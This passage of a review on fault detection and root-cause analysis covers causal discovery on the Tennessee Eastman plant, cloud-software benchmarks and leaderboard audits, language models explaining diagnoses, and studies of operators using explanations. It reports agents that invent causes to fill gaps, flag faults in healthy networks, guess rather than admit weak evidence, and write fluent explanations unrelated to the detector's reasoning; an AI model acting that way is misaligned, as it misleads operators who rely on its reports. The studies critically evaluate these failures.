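*Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* first trained a neural network to detect Tennessee Eastman faults from all 52 variables, with an accuracy of 87.2 per cent. Retraining it on the ten variables with the highest SHAP scores left the accuracy unchanged, so most of the 52 were evidently unnecessary for detection. The balanced accuracy, which gives faulty and normal readings equal weight, rose from 65.0 to 71.1 per cent.

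Five causal discovery algorithms then produced graphs of these ten variables and the fault. The paper emphasises that cooling and stripper variables are prominent in all five. This agreement is partly due to SHAP, which had already selected those variables. The graphs also give different starting points for finding the cause. The PC algorithm puts the stripper's outflow at the root, while NOTEARS puts the reactor's cooling-water flow there. LiNGAM gives the stripper temperature the strongest direct influence on the fault.

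Arrows of this last kind point the wrong way. In the simulation, the user switches on a disturbance and the plant's variables respond, so a stripper temperature cannot cause the fault. Each algorithm also produced a single graph for the ten variables rather than one per fault, so an operator could not use it to distinguish warm cooling water (IDV4) from a sticking valve (IDV14). The true origins of most of the faults are known, but the paper does not compare the graphs with them.

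The same paper cites 2024 work by Liu and Jafarpour, who combined a graph attention network with a map of Granger causes on this plant. The paper describes such maps as able to pinpoint the source of a deviation. To confirm that, a researcher would have to show that the map traces the deviation to the disturbance and not just to the first sensor that reacted. The attention weights would need a separate check because the ones Ammar Khodja and colleagues examined did not match the plant's physical links.

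In *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) tested their method on simulated data, where the true cause was known. The method is meant to explain why a prediction model suddenly makes a large error, which some detectors use as the signal to raise an alarm. It learns a graph that connects the inputs, the predicted quantity and the prediction error, then computes Shapley values for the noise terms, as the Amazon group did with a known graph.

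In the main example, X1 affects X2, which affects the predicted quantity. Each of 50 trials added a disturbance of 20 to X1. The causal method correctly ranked X1 first. Five methods that ignore causal structure, including a version of integrated gradients, almost never did, and most chose X2. The model can predict well from X2 alone, so a method that ranks inputs by their usefulness for prediction tends to select it.

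Yokoyama and colleagues also noted that their method can select the wrong variable when the disturbance is smaller than the average value of the disturbed variable's ordinary noise term, or when the root cause has no causal effect on the predicted quantity. The second condition could easily arise in a plant. For example, if a network predicts the reactor temperature partly from a spare thermometer and that thermometer breaks, the prediction becomes wrong and the alarm goes off. But the thermometer's reading does not affect the reactor's temperature, so the method may rank a healthy variable first.

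### Faults injected into cloud software

Researchers can break cloud software hundreds of times, which they cannot do with a real chemical plant. Such software can consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job, such as managing a web shop's shopping cart, and exchange requests with each other over a network. A fault in the cart service can slow down the front page, so symptoms spread between services much as they do between the units of a plant.

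*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) describes RCAEval, a public collection of 735 failures in three demonstration applications: Online Boutique (12 services), Sock Shop (15) and Train Ticket (64). The researchers ran each application under artificial traffic and then disturbed one service, for instance by overloading its processor, using up its memory or dropping its network packets. In 90 of the failures they inserted programming errors instead.

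Pham first tested nine causal discovery methods on simulated data with a known causal graph of 10 or 50 variables. No method had an F1 score above 0.54, and scores fell as the graphs grew. The F1 score combines the share of true arrows that a method finds with the share of its arrows that are true. The methods were consistently better at finding links than at finding their direction.

Pham then compared 21 root-cause methods. Two of them, NSigma and BARO, don't use a graph. NSigma, one of the simplest, ranks each measurement by its z-score, which is how many standard deviations it is from its normal mean. BARO does the same with the median and the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data.

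The other methods in the table do use causal structure. CIRCA scores how far each variable departs from the value predicted from its parents in the causal graph. RCD searches small groups of measurements for those whose behaviour changed at the onset of the fault. CausalRCA uses a neural network to learn a causal graph, then ranks the graph's nodes with PageRank. The figures are Avg@5 scores, averaged over five fault types. The "late" columns give the scores when Pham supplied an onset time 60 seconds after the true one.

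| Method | Online Boutique, exact onset | Online Boutique, late onset | Train Ticket, exact onset | Train Ticket, late onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO (no graph) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| NSigma (no graph) | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| CIRCA | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| RCD | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| CausalRCA | 0.82 | Needs no onset | 0.25 | Needs no onset |
| PC algorithm with PageRank | 0.30 | Needs no onset | 0.10 | Needs no onset |
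| Random choice | 0.25 | Needs no onset | 0.07 | Needs no onset |

The two methods without a graph did best when they had the exact onset. They were also the fastest, taking about a hundredth of a second per failure on Train Ticket, compared with 22 minutes for CausalRCA and 63 minutes for CIRCA. Methods that learned a complete graph with the PC algorithm or Granger causality were barely better than guessing.

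Okati and colleagues proved that a weak anomaly rarely produces a much stronger one, which helps to explain why such simple methods can work. In fault A, the three readings have z-scores of 5, 4.5 and 4.1, so ranking by z-score also puts the first component at the top. The injected faults suit these methods too, because overloading a service's processor directly raises a quantity that the monitoring software records. The root cause is therefore one of the measurements and usually changes a lot.

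A small calculation explains the damage done by a late onset. Suppose the software treats 11 minutes of readings as normal, but the fault began before the last of them. A reading that shifts by a large amount D then raises the supposedly normal mean by D/11 and the standard deviation to about 0.29 × D. The z-score of the fault becomes

(D − D/11) / (0.29 × D) ≈ 3.2

whatever the size of D. The root cause and its strongest symptoms all get nearly the same score, so their order is close to random. CIRCA also relies on means and standard deviations. The median and interquartile range hardly move when one reading in 11 is abnormal, which is why BARO's scores barely change.

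Pham helped develop BARO. The comparison put CIRCA at a disadvantage because CIRCA normally uses a map of which service calls which. Pham had no such map and used the PC algorithm to learn a graph instead. The rankings also differed greatly between simulated datasets. On ten-variable data from RCD's developers, RCD scored 0.89 and BARO 0.22, while on data from CIRCA's developers, BARO scored 0.92 and RCD 0.28. Pham concludes that scores on simulated data may be poor predictors of performance on real systems.

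A further experiment tested how much causal analysis adds to a severity score, which measures how abnormal each service is. Pham's own method, TORAI, groups services by severity and then applies causal analysis within each group. On Train Ticket, AC@1 was 0.71 with the severity score alone, 0.10 with the causal step alone, and 0.77 with the complete method. The causal step may therefore contribute something, but most of the accuracy comes from the severity score.

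Pham also tried five methods on ten failures from a large internet provider's production system. Engineers had already confirmed the causes. BARO ranked the right component first in seven failures, TORAI in six, CIRCA in two and RCD in one. The sample is small, and BARO and TORAI differ by only one failure.

A method that correctly names the faulty service may still leave the operator to find out what is wrong with it. On a later set of Train Ticket failures, BARO ranked the right service first in 67 per cent of cases, but ranked the right measurement, such as that service's processor use, first in only 40 per cent.

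### An audit of the leaderboards

Published rankings usually average over several applications, but an operator has to choose a method for one. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, reran 16 methods on 11 applications or traffic scenarios from the public benchmarks RCAEval, PetShop and OpenRCA. OpenRCA's own leaderboard ranks language-model agents.

They found that one method's lead over another is reliable when it is larger than its spread, the standard deviation of the lead across applications. On PetShop, RCD's AC@1 is on average 0.135 higher than BARO's. The differences in the four traffic scenarios are −0.154, 0.192, 0.375 and 0.125, so BARO is better in the first scenario, and the spread of about 0.22 is larger than the average lead. Among pairs of published methods, 14 of the 15 leads larger than their spread held everywhere, while six of the eight smaller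 ones reversed somewhere.

The audit also compared two releases of RCAEval, which one group of researchers had recorded separately from the same three applications. The table gives AC@1. The last two rows show simple rules that Hu and colleagues added. One picks the measurement with the largest z-score, and the other ranks services by their largest relative change after discarding small deviations.

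| Method | Online Boutique, first release | Online Boutique, second release | Sock Shop, first release | Sock Shop, second release | Train Ticket, first release | Train Ticket, second release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CIRCA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Largest z-score | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Largest relative change | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.79 |

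BARO's score fell sharply on two applications because the second release also records disk activity. In 81 of the 90 Sock Shop failures, BARO ranked the database's disk activity first, whatever the fault was. The right service was still among its first three candidates in 96 per cent of these failures. CIRCA, which uses a graph, was much more stable.

Simple rules still outscored the best published methods, even though BARO lost its lead. On the second release, the relative-change rule had the highest average, 0.82, compared with 0.66 for CIRCA, the best published method. On PetShop, a correlation-based rule included with the benchmark averaged 0.64, compared with 0.45 for CIRCA, again the best published method. Hu and colleagues also cite Fang and colleagues, who found that a simple rule matches the best reported results on existing benchmarks.

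Some published scores may reflect software or data errors rather than the method's accuracy. After an update to a software library, CausalRCA failed without an error message and returned the columns of the input file in their original order. A duplicated column name in 50 of the 125 Online Boutique files made CIRCA do the same in nearly all of those files. Removing the duplicate raised CIRCA's AC@1 on Online Boutique from 0.43 to 0.67. Pham's score for CIRCA may be too low for the same reason.

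The choice of input file matters just as much. For two of the applications, the first release contains both a full table of measurements and a shorter one. BARO scored 0.85 on Sock Shop with the shorter table and 0.20 with the full one, which the released program reads. Readers can rarely check such choices, because none of the 21 papers whose releases Hu and colleagues could open provides the individual results behind its main comparison.

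### Deep causal models

Rahman and colleagues replace the fitted equations with neural networks, one for each variable, and connect them according to the causal graph. Two variables with a hidden common cause share a random input. To test one variable, the software trains a normal and a faulty copy of the whole model. The network for the tested variable must be identical in both copies, but the others may differ. If the faulty copy still can't reproduce the faulty readings, the tested variable must be a root cause.

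Suppose the chain repeatedly gives the readings of fault A (5, 10 and 10). The model can reproduce them by changing only the equation for X1, so it still fits when the equation for X2 is held fixed. If the equation for X1 is held fixed, the model cannot reproduce an X1 that stays near 5. Training is never perfect, so the method ranks the variables by the mismatch that remains when each one's equation is held fixed.

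On 125 Sock Shop failures, the new method's AC@1 was 0.88, compared with 0.75 for NSigma and 0.74 for BARO. On Online Boutique it scored 0.78, but its leads over the next two methods (0.71 and 0.70) were not statistically significant. Hu and colleagues' relative-change rule scored 0.93 on what appear to be the same Sock Shop failures, and in their runs BARO scored 0.85. The new method's lead on Sock Shop is therefore about as large as the difference between the two groups' scores for BARO.

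Rahman and colleagues also tested the deep causal model on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with 38 variables and a known causal graph. When the altered variable was in the data, the model ranked it first in 88 per cent of 52 tests, and a competitor called RCG ranked it first in all of them. The researchers then hid that variable, so the correct answer became all the variables it directly affects. RCG fell to about 50 per cent, while the model stayed at about 85 per cent and the best competitor reached 73 per cent.

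An operator facing IDV4 needs this ability because no sensor measures the incoming water. But the method assumes a graph without loops, so it can't include the reactor's temperature controller, which creates a loop, unless the model has a copy of each variable for every time step.

Errors in the graph reduced the method's accuracy only moderately. With the correct graph, the method recovered all the root causes in 84 to 88 per cent of simulated cases. Adding 50 per cent more links, all false, left that figure at 84 per cent, while deleting half of the true links lowered it to 76 per cent.

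### What injected faults leave out

When researchers inject a fault, they know where the disturbance entered, which plant records seldom show. They can also stop the injection and see whether the symptoms disappear, which directly tests whether the disturbance caused them. But faults that are easy to inject differ from many that operators face.

The injected faults start suddenly. RCAEval's standard analysis window is 20 minutes around the moment of injection, and even its memory leak must become detectable within that time. A bearing that wears out over months has no comparable onset. Any recent period that the software treats as normal will already contain some wear, a more severe form of the late-onset problem. None of the cloud tests shows how the methods would perform on such gradual faults.

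RCAEval also disturbs only one service at a time. Suppose the chain has two faults, with N1 at 10 and N3 at −5. The readings are 10, 20 and 15, and the z-scores are 10, 8.9 and 6.1. An operator who checks the two components with the highest z-scores will inspect the healthy second component and miss the fault in the third. The noise terms, 10, 0 and −5, identify both faults.

Rahman and colleagues simulated cases of this kind, in which a symptom can exceed a root cause. With ten variables, BARO and NSigma found the complete set of root causes in 14 per cent of cases. Three graph-based methods did so in 28 to 36 per cent, and the deep causal model in 54 per cent. Using causal structure clearly helps here, although even the best method missed part of the set in nearly half of the cases.

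Ranking variables by the size of their deviation can also fail when there is feedback. In the cloud tests, the overloaded processor stays visibly overloaded. Under IDV4, only the cooling valve stays abnormal, so a method such as BARO would probably rank it near the top. Good results on cloud software may therefore not carry over to a controlled plant.

Pham partly tested the effect of missing measurements by deleting traces, the records of each request's path through the services. On Train Ticket, TORAI's Avg@5 fell from 0.89 with complete traces to 0.72 when 70 per cent of the services had none. With no traces at all, its accuracy partly recovered, perhaps because incomplete traces are misleading. Every service still reported its processor and memory use, so the test is closer to losing one of several sensors on each machine than to having a machine with no sensors.

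## Controlled tests of language models as diagnostic explainers

An operator who receives a ranked list of variables or services must still work out what happened and what to do about it. Several research groups now use a language model for this step, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, like those behind chatbots. A numerical detector still monitors the sensors and raises the alarm. Software then combines the detector's output, a summary of the readings, and passages from manuals and maintenance records into one prompt, and the language model writes a probable cause and a recommended action.

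Language models could help with faults such as IDV4, whose root cause no sensor measures, because they can suggest warm cooling water as the cause and recommend checking the inlet pipe with a thermometer.

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) uses this design with a deep convolutional network as the detector. The network supplies the most probable faults, and the software looks up each one in a database that describes, step by step, how the fault changes sensor readings. The language model uses this information to write a report that names a fault, explains its mechanism, gives reasons against the other candidates and recommends maintenance.

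### FaultExplainer on the Tennessee Eastman process

*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) tested the design with PCA as the detector instead of a deep network. The software measures how far the principal components have moved from normal and raises an alarm when this measure stays above its threshold for six readings in a row. It then selects the six variables that contribute most to the measure and gives the language model their percentage changes, along with a description of the plant. In one version, the prompt also lists the 15 faults with known causes, and the language model has to name the three most likely.

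PCA detected 11 of the 15 faults. OpenAI's GPT-4o included a correct answer among its three candidates for seven of them, and o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did so for nine. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

The scoring was generous. Khan and colleagues treat some faults as equivalent because they cannot be told apart from the six changes, so IDV4 (warm cooling water) counts as a correct answer for IDV14 (a sticking valve), even though the two faults need different repairs. The table shows four of the 11 faults, with each model's candidates in order.

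| True fault | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| IDV7, loss of pressure in the C supply | 7, 6, 8 | 7, 6, 1 |
| IDV10, varying temperature of the C feed | 6, 1, 4 | 13, 1, 7 |
| IDV11, varying temperature of the reactor's cooling water | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 3, 14 |
| IDV14, sticking cooling-water valve | 4, 6, 5 | 4, 14, 7 |

GPT-4o received credit for IDV14, a sticking valve, although it did not list one as a cause. It also listed IDV6, a loss of the A feed, for all 11 faults, so its correct answer on IDV6 is little evidence that it could diagnose that fault. GPT-4o ranked the exact fault first in two of the 11 cases, and o1-preview did so in three.

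IDV10 shows that a wrong explanation can be convincing. The flow of A had risen by 44 per cent, but GPT-4o still put a loss of that feed first, suggesting that the controller was compensating for it. o1-preview gave a much better explanation, proposing that the reactions had slowed down, so the controllers were supplying more A and more steam to strip unreacted material from the product. This accounted for all six changes but was still wrong. Khan and colleagues attribute the error partly to PCA, which had selected variables only indirectly related to the fault. However, the list did point to the right unit, since three of the six variables were the stripper's temperature, steam flow and steam valve, and the disturbed feed enters the plant at the stripper.

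In a second version, the prompt contained no list of faults. The researchers themselves judged that both models named the correct cause or a related one for eight of the 11 faults. A related cause could be broad. For IDV14, GPT-4o first proposed a malfunction of the cooling system, which is true but doesn't tell the operator whether to check the valve or the water.

### Adding a knowledge graph

In *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch (2026) gave the language model more structured information. They simulated a petrol car and an electric car in real time, connected each simulation to a physical controller, and injected faults by scaling one signal. Their knowledge graph links each possible fault location to the signals it affects directly and those it affects later.

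The software compares each signal with a healthy run of the same drive and retrieves similar past cases. It then scores each candidate location c:

S(c) = α × S_evidence(c) + (1 − α) × S_retrieval(c)

S_evidence measures how abnormal the signals linked to c are, S_retrieval measures the support from past cases, and α sets the balance between them. The language model receives the ranked candidates and the evidence, then writes a final ranking with an explanation.

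The two best language models ranked the true location first in 90 per cent of the petrol car's windows and 94 per cent of the electric car's. Combining the window diagnoses from one of them, Gemma-3 27B, within each recording gave the right location for all 13.

Those 13 recordings contain one type of fault at eight locations, and each location has its own signal in the data. In the example published for the petrol car, the faulty engine-speed signal has an abnormality score of 20.0 and the next highest signal has 4.5, so picking the signal with the highest score would also have found the fault. The published results compare five language models with each other, but not with the ranking that the software had computed before calling them, so it is unclear whether the language model improved the diagnosis. Both explanations in the paper accompany correct diagnoses, so the paper does not show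 what an engineer would read when the diagnosis is wrong.

Wei and Fink (2026) present AgentRCA in *Agentic root cause analysis through evidence-grounded reasoning*. According to Kim, it pairs a language model that can call software tools with a model of the system's normal dynamics, and uses them to compare fault hypotheses. Liang and Sin (2026) have a language model coordinate convolutional and other diagnostic tools on the Tennessee Eastman process. Kim notes that studies of such systems mainly evaluate the diagnoses, reports or causal chains that the whole pipeline produces. Kim instead tested whether the combination is at least as accurate as its best component.

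### Kim's test of combined diagnoses

The study covers seven language models: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 from Chinese developers. It uses five datasets: CWRU, Paderborn, Tennessee Eastman, XJTU-SY and Lam 9600. XJTU-SY comes from bearings run to failure, and Lam 9600 contains recordings from a commercial machine that etches metal on semiconductor wafers.

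Kim called each language model three times per case. In the first call, the model read a text summary of the sensor data and chose a diagnosis from a fixed list. The second call repeated the same prompt, because a language model's answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. The third call added one sentence to the prompt, giving a diagnosis from an outside source. That diagnosis has an effect only if answers differ from the first call more often in the third call than in the second.

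For the main test, Kim fixed the procedure in advance and used 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs, 25 each of normal operation, IDV1, IDV4, IDV6, IDV13 and IDV15. The outside diagnosis came from a specialist model, a logistic regression trained on other runs. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each class. A further Tennessee Eastman test and the bearing tests used random forests as specialists. None of the specialists was a deep network, so the results might differ with a deep detector that makes different errors.

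The language models alone were right in 64.67 per cent of cases on average. With the specialist's diagnosis in the prompt, they reached 77.43 per cent, still below the specialist's own 83.33 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this shortfall is 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the language model or the specialist gave it separately would have achieved 92.76 per cent.

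Kim's counts show where the accuracy went. Seven models and 150 runs make 1,050 cases.

| Who was right alone | Cases | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the specialist | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

The 140 errors in the second row are missed corrections, in which the specialist was right and the language model kept its wrong answer. In one, Qwen 3.8 diagnosed a loss of the A feed (IDV6) and kept that answer after the specialist correctly diagnosed a change in feed composition (IDV1). The 15 errors in the third row are harmful acceptances, in which the language model gave up a correct answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly classified a run as normal, then switched to the specialist's incorrect diagnosis of a sticking valve. Accepting the specialist's answer every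 time would have given 875 correct diagnoses, compared with 813 for the combination.

The models behind these averages responded to the specialist very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97 per cent of the specialist's corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers and accepted none of the corrections, so the advice did not improve its accuracy, which already matched the specialist's.

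Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either. Harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161, and accuracy was 76.1 per cent. When the prompt also reminded each model of its earlier diagnosis, harmful acceptances fell to zero and missed corrections rose to 215. Replacing the logistic regression with a random forest left the shortfall almost unchanged at 5.7 points.

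Part of the problem may come from the prompt, which described the specialist's diagnosis as a prior that was not itself physical evidence. Kim acknowledges that this wording could have led the models to discount the diagnosis. Kim also chose a specialist that disagreed with the language models often enough to study, so the 9.4-point gap between the specialist and the ideal choice may not be typical.

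The bearing tests gave less clear results. Of 22 comparisons on Paderborn and XJTU-SY, the combination was reliably worse than the better source in three and reliably better in one. The other 18 were inconclusive. On CWRU, the combination scored below the better source in all 28 estimates, but the forests made too few errors there for a reliable comparison.

### Physical evidence and more reasoning

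A separate experiment on CWRU tested how easily wrong advice could overturn a correct diagnosis. Kim added a sentence saying that an engineer who had inspected the machine suspected a fault that Kim knew to be wrong. Some prompts described the vibration only in general terms, such as its energy in broad frequency bands. Others added the expected fault frequencies, the strength of the envelope peaks at those frequencies, and the machine part each frequency corresponds to.

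The comparison used only cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from both descriptions. After subtracting changes that also occurred in the repeated call, wrong advice overturned an average of 34.1 per cent of correct answers with the general description and 9.5 per cent with the physical evidence. Six of the seven models improved with the physical evidence, while GLM-5.3 stayed the same. Specific evidence, such as an outer-race peak at 107.3 hertz, evidently helps a language model reject a wrong suggestion.

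The same idea did not work on the Tennessee Eastman process, probably because the prompts added no new calculation. Kim only rearranged the same 52 variables by plant section, whereas the bearing prompts included the result of an envelope analysis.

Kim reran the main test with four models at a higher reasoning setting. Their accuracy without advice rose by 5.2 points, but their combined accuracy rose by only 2.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Combined accuracy fell short of the better source by 6.3 points at the low setting and 4.2 at the high one, though with only four models, neither gap is clearly different from zero. On CWRU, more reasoning did not reliably change accuracy or the effect of wrong advice.

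In a small check on a real etching machine, wrong advice overturned six of 23 correct diagnoses. None of those six had changed in the repeated call.

A plant could avoid the lost accuracy by keeping the specialist's diagnosis and using the language model only to explain it. But the specialist was wrong on 25 of the 150 runs, and the language model would write explanations for those wrong diagnoses too. Kim's prompts asked only for a diagnosis and forbade written reasons, so the test doesn't show how good such explanations would be.

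### Incidents in cloud software

In tests on cloud software, a language model works as an agent, choosing its own queries, reading the results and deciding what to look at next. In the OpenRCA benchmark, it must identify up to three things about a failure: the component, the reason and the time. According to Hu and colleagues, the scoring program calculates the fraction of the requested items that are correct and accepts a time within a minute of the true one.

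Early scores were very low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 11.28 per cent using RCA-Agent, the method supplied with OpenRCA, according to a guide by the software company Augment Code. That score is weak evidence about current models, and the method itself may have lowered it. According to *EviRCA* (2026), RCA-Agent writes and runs programs on the raw data over many steps, which is costly and unstable. EviRCA instead extracts the evidence with a fixed program and uses the language model only for the final reasoning. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that language models diagnosed industrial faults best from summary statistics.

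More recent agents do much better at finding the faulty component. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), Qwen3.7-Plus located the root cause in 83.6 per cent of cases with its most accurate set of tools. It considered the true cause at some point in at least 96 per cent of its investigations, so most errors came from dropping the right answer after finding it. Even when the agent had all the tools and had found the right component, it named the type of failure correctly only 55.7 per cent of the time.

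*Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (2026) tested language-model agents on 96 computer-network incidents and 40 healthy networks. The agents built on the strongest models reported a fault in almost every healthy network. Giving them a tool with formal rules that connect faults to symptoms reduced the false alarms and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's F1 score for locating faults from 0.672 to 0.757. As with the bearings, the improvement came from giving the agents existing domain knowledge.

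### When the account is fluent but wrong

A well-written explanation may have nothing to do with how the detector reached its result. In the aircraft system, the language model receives the network's most probable faults and the database's mechanism for each. If the network identified a fuel fault from an artefact of the simulator, the report would still describe the textbook mechanism of a fuel fault. The database's causal chains also come from the software that injects the faults, so the text will match the simulated fault whenever the network names it correctly, regardless of how it did so.

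The problem largely disappears if the diagnostic model, unlike a deep classifier, already contains the causal relations. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) uses a language model to explain diagnoses from a physics-based model, so the explanation can contain the actual reasons for the diagnosis.

None of the studies by Khan, Ouarrad or Kim and their colleagues measured whether the language model's text matched the detector's calculation. An experimenter could test this directly and fairly easily by training one detector to recognise IDV4 from the reactor temperature and another to recognise it from the cooling valve, then asking the language model to explain an alarm from each. If the two explanations were the same, at least one would not describe how its detector works. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026)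 addresses a similar question about faults in neural networks, but the explanations it examines are groups of measurements rather than written accounts.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) tested whether language models' reasoning follows the chain of causes in a system. It simplified the task of diagnosing cloud failures to study the reasoning separately from the surrounding software. Accuracy was low across the models tested, and their reasoning often contradicted the way faults spread through the system. Fixing on an early suspect, choosing evidence arbitrarily and getting stuck each strongly predicted a wrong answer. Letting the models work as agents often helped little or made results worse, particularly for smaller models.

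*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) found similar errors in newer agents. One agent blamed an advertising service whose readings were always noisy and never examined the database storage, where the fault was. Other agents invented causes to fill gaps in the evidence, or gave up on a data source after one failed query.

An agent can also reach a correct diagnosis for poor reasons. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes three investigations in which the agent named the right component and the right cause but scored zero for the evidence it had collected. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would count all three as complete successes. *Diviner* (2026) adds that this kind of scoring can reward an agent for guessing when it should admit that the evidence is insufficient.

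### Hypotheses that an operator can check

Defenders of the design can reply that it does not matter how the model arrived at a hypothesis if the operator can test it. If the model suggests that the cooling water is arriving too warm, the operator can check the temperature with a thermometer, even if the suggestion was a lucky guess.

Some of the newest systems are built around this idea. *OperAItor* (2026) asks its language model for a ranked list of faults in a chemical plant, with evidence for and against each one and checks that would help an operator tell the faults apart. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, requires each hypothesis to be a single causal statement that evidence could refute, accompanied by at least one piece of counter-evidence or a statement that the search found none.

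Other systems restrict how the language model gathers evidence. In *DAGR*, Sinha, Harsh and colleagues have the model write short analysis programs that record every step, so an engineer can rerun them. *Agentic4PDM* (2026) lets the model propose measurements on a machine, but a separate program controls which ones may run and how their results may affect the diagnosis.

For the sticking valve, IDV14, checking FaultExplainer's candidate causes in order would lead an operator to the fault with o1-preview's list but not with GPT-4o's. With o1-preview's list, the operator would measure the cooling water, find it normal, then check the valve and discover the fault. GPT-4o's list starts with the same wrong answer, followed by a loss of the A feed and warm water at the condenser, so all three checks would come back negative. The operator would at least know that the list was wrong, which a fluent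 explanation without any checks would not have revealed.

The reply is much weaker when checks are slow or expensive. o1-preview mistakenly attributed IDV10 to a slow drift in the reactions. Ruling that out could take laboratory work, and the feed temperature would keep varying in the meantime. If an agent also raises false alarms about nearly every healthy system and gives three hypotheses each time, the maintenance team will spend most of its checks on equipment that works.

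Agreement between several language models cannot replace a physical check. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* has separate agents analyse the same incident by different methods and ranks a hypothesis higher if they converge on it. This should catch some careless errors. But if the agents all receive the same readings, and those readings omit the temperature of the incoming water, they can all agree on the wrong cause.

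## Studies of operators and reports from working plants

The direct way to test whether an explanation helps an operator make better decisions is to give two groups the same detector output, add an explanation for one group, and compare what they do. Tests on recordings can't show this, because they don't measure how people respond. Few researchers have run such a comparison with real industrial tasks.

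### Heatmaps in a circuit-board factory

The best evidence for explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards each and reject any board with a missing, wrong or faulty component. Every worker saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison, and a quality score from 0 to 100 computed by an image-recognition program. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the places where the program had detected a possible defect.

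| Measure (%) | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Defective boards found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| Program followed when it was right | 93.5 | 98.6 | Not applicable |
| Program overruled when it was wrong | 86.4 | 96.9 | Not applicable |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2. Workers spent about five seconds on each photograph with or without the heatmap. Those who saw only the score did worse than the program did on its own.

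The bottom row is based on very few photographs. Of the 200 boards, 28 were defective, and the program's scores imply that it missed two of them and wrongly rejected three good ones. Each worker therefore had only five chances to overrule it correctly, and different errors might have been harder to spot.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap again helped, raising balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. But the radiologists who saw it overruled the program's errors slightly less often (50.8 per cent, compared with 57.7). They did better overall because they followed the program more often when it was right (82.1 per cent, compared with 72.4). Only the factory results support the researchers' conclusion that explanations also help experts catch the program's mistakes.

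The factory task suits heatmaps unusually well. A worker can compare the coloured spot with the photograph of a good board and know within seconds whether a component is missing. An operator who sees the cooling valve at the top of a SHAP list can also check it and will find it wide open, but this doesn't show that the valve is faulty. The factory workers also didn't have to find a root cause. They only had to reject the board, and someone else could work out which machine had left the component off.

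### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of a program's answers on 1,626 people recruited online. They judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers selected questions on which the program was about as accurate as the people, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Some participants saw the program's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument.

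People working with the program did better on all three tasks than people alone or the program alone. Explanations did not improve results significantly more than showing the program's confidence did. They made people more likely to accept the program's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The effect on accuracy depends on how often the program is right. If that share is p, and an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by a and of wrong answers by b, then on a yes-or-no question

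change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

For the radiologists, p was 0.9, a was 9.7 points and b was 6.9 points, a gain of about 8 correct answers per 100. If the program had been right only 40 per cent of the time, the same shifts in behaviour would have slightly lowered their accuracy. This matters for fault detection because a detector can be almost perfect on familiar bearings and close to chance on new ones. An explanation that makes its output more persuasive would do harm on the new bearings, where the operator should be most suspicious of it.

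Plant engineers may resist wrong advice better than people recruited online, since they know the equipment. A pilot study by Bansal and colleagues suggests that people are also less inclined to accept a program's mistakes when it highlights the words that support the other answer as well as its own. But in the main study, a version that showed both sides only when the program was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy.

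Bansal and colleagues also point out a weakness in earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy on their own and 74.6 per cent with help from a program that explained its answers. The program alone reached 87.0 per cent, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

### Comparing the team with its better member

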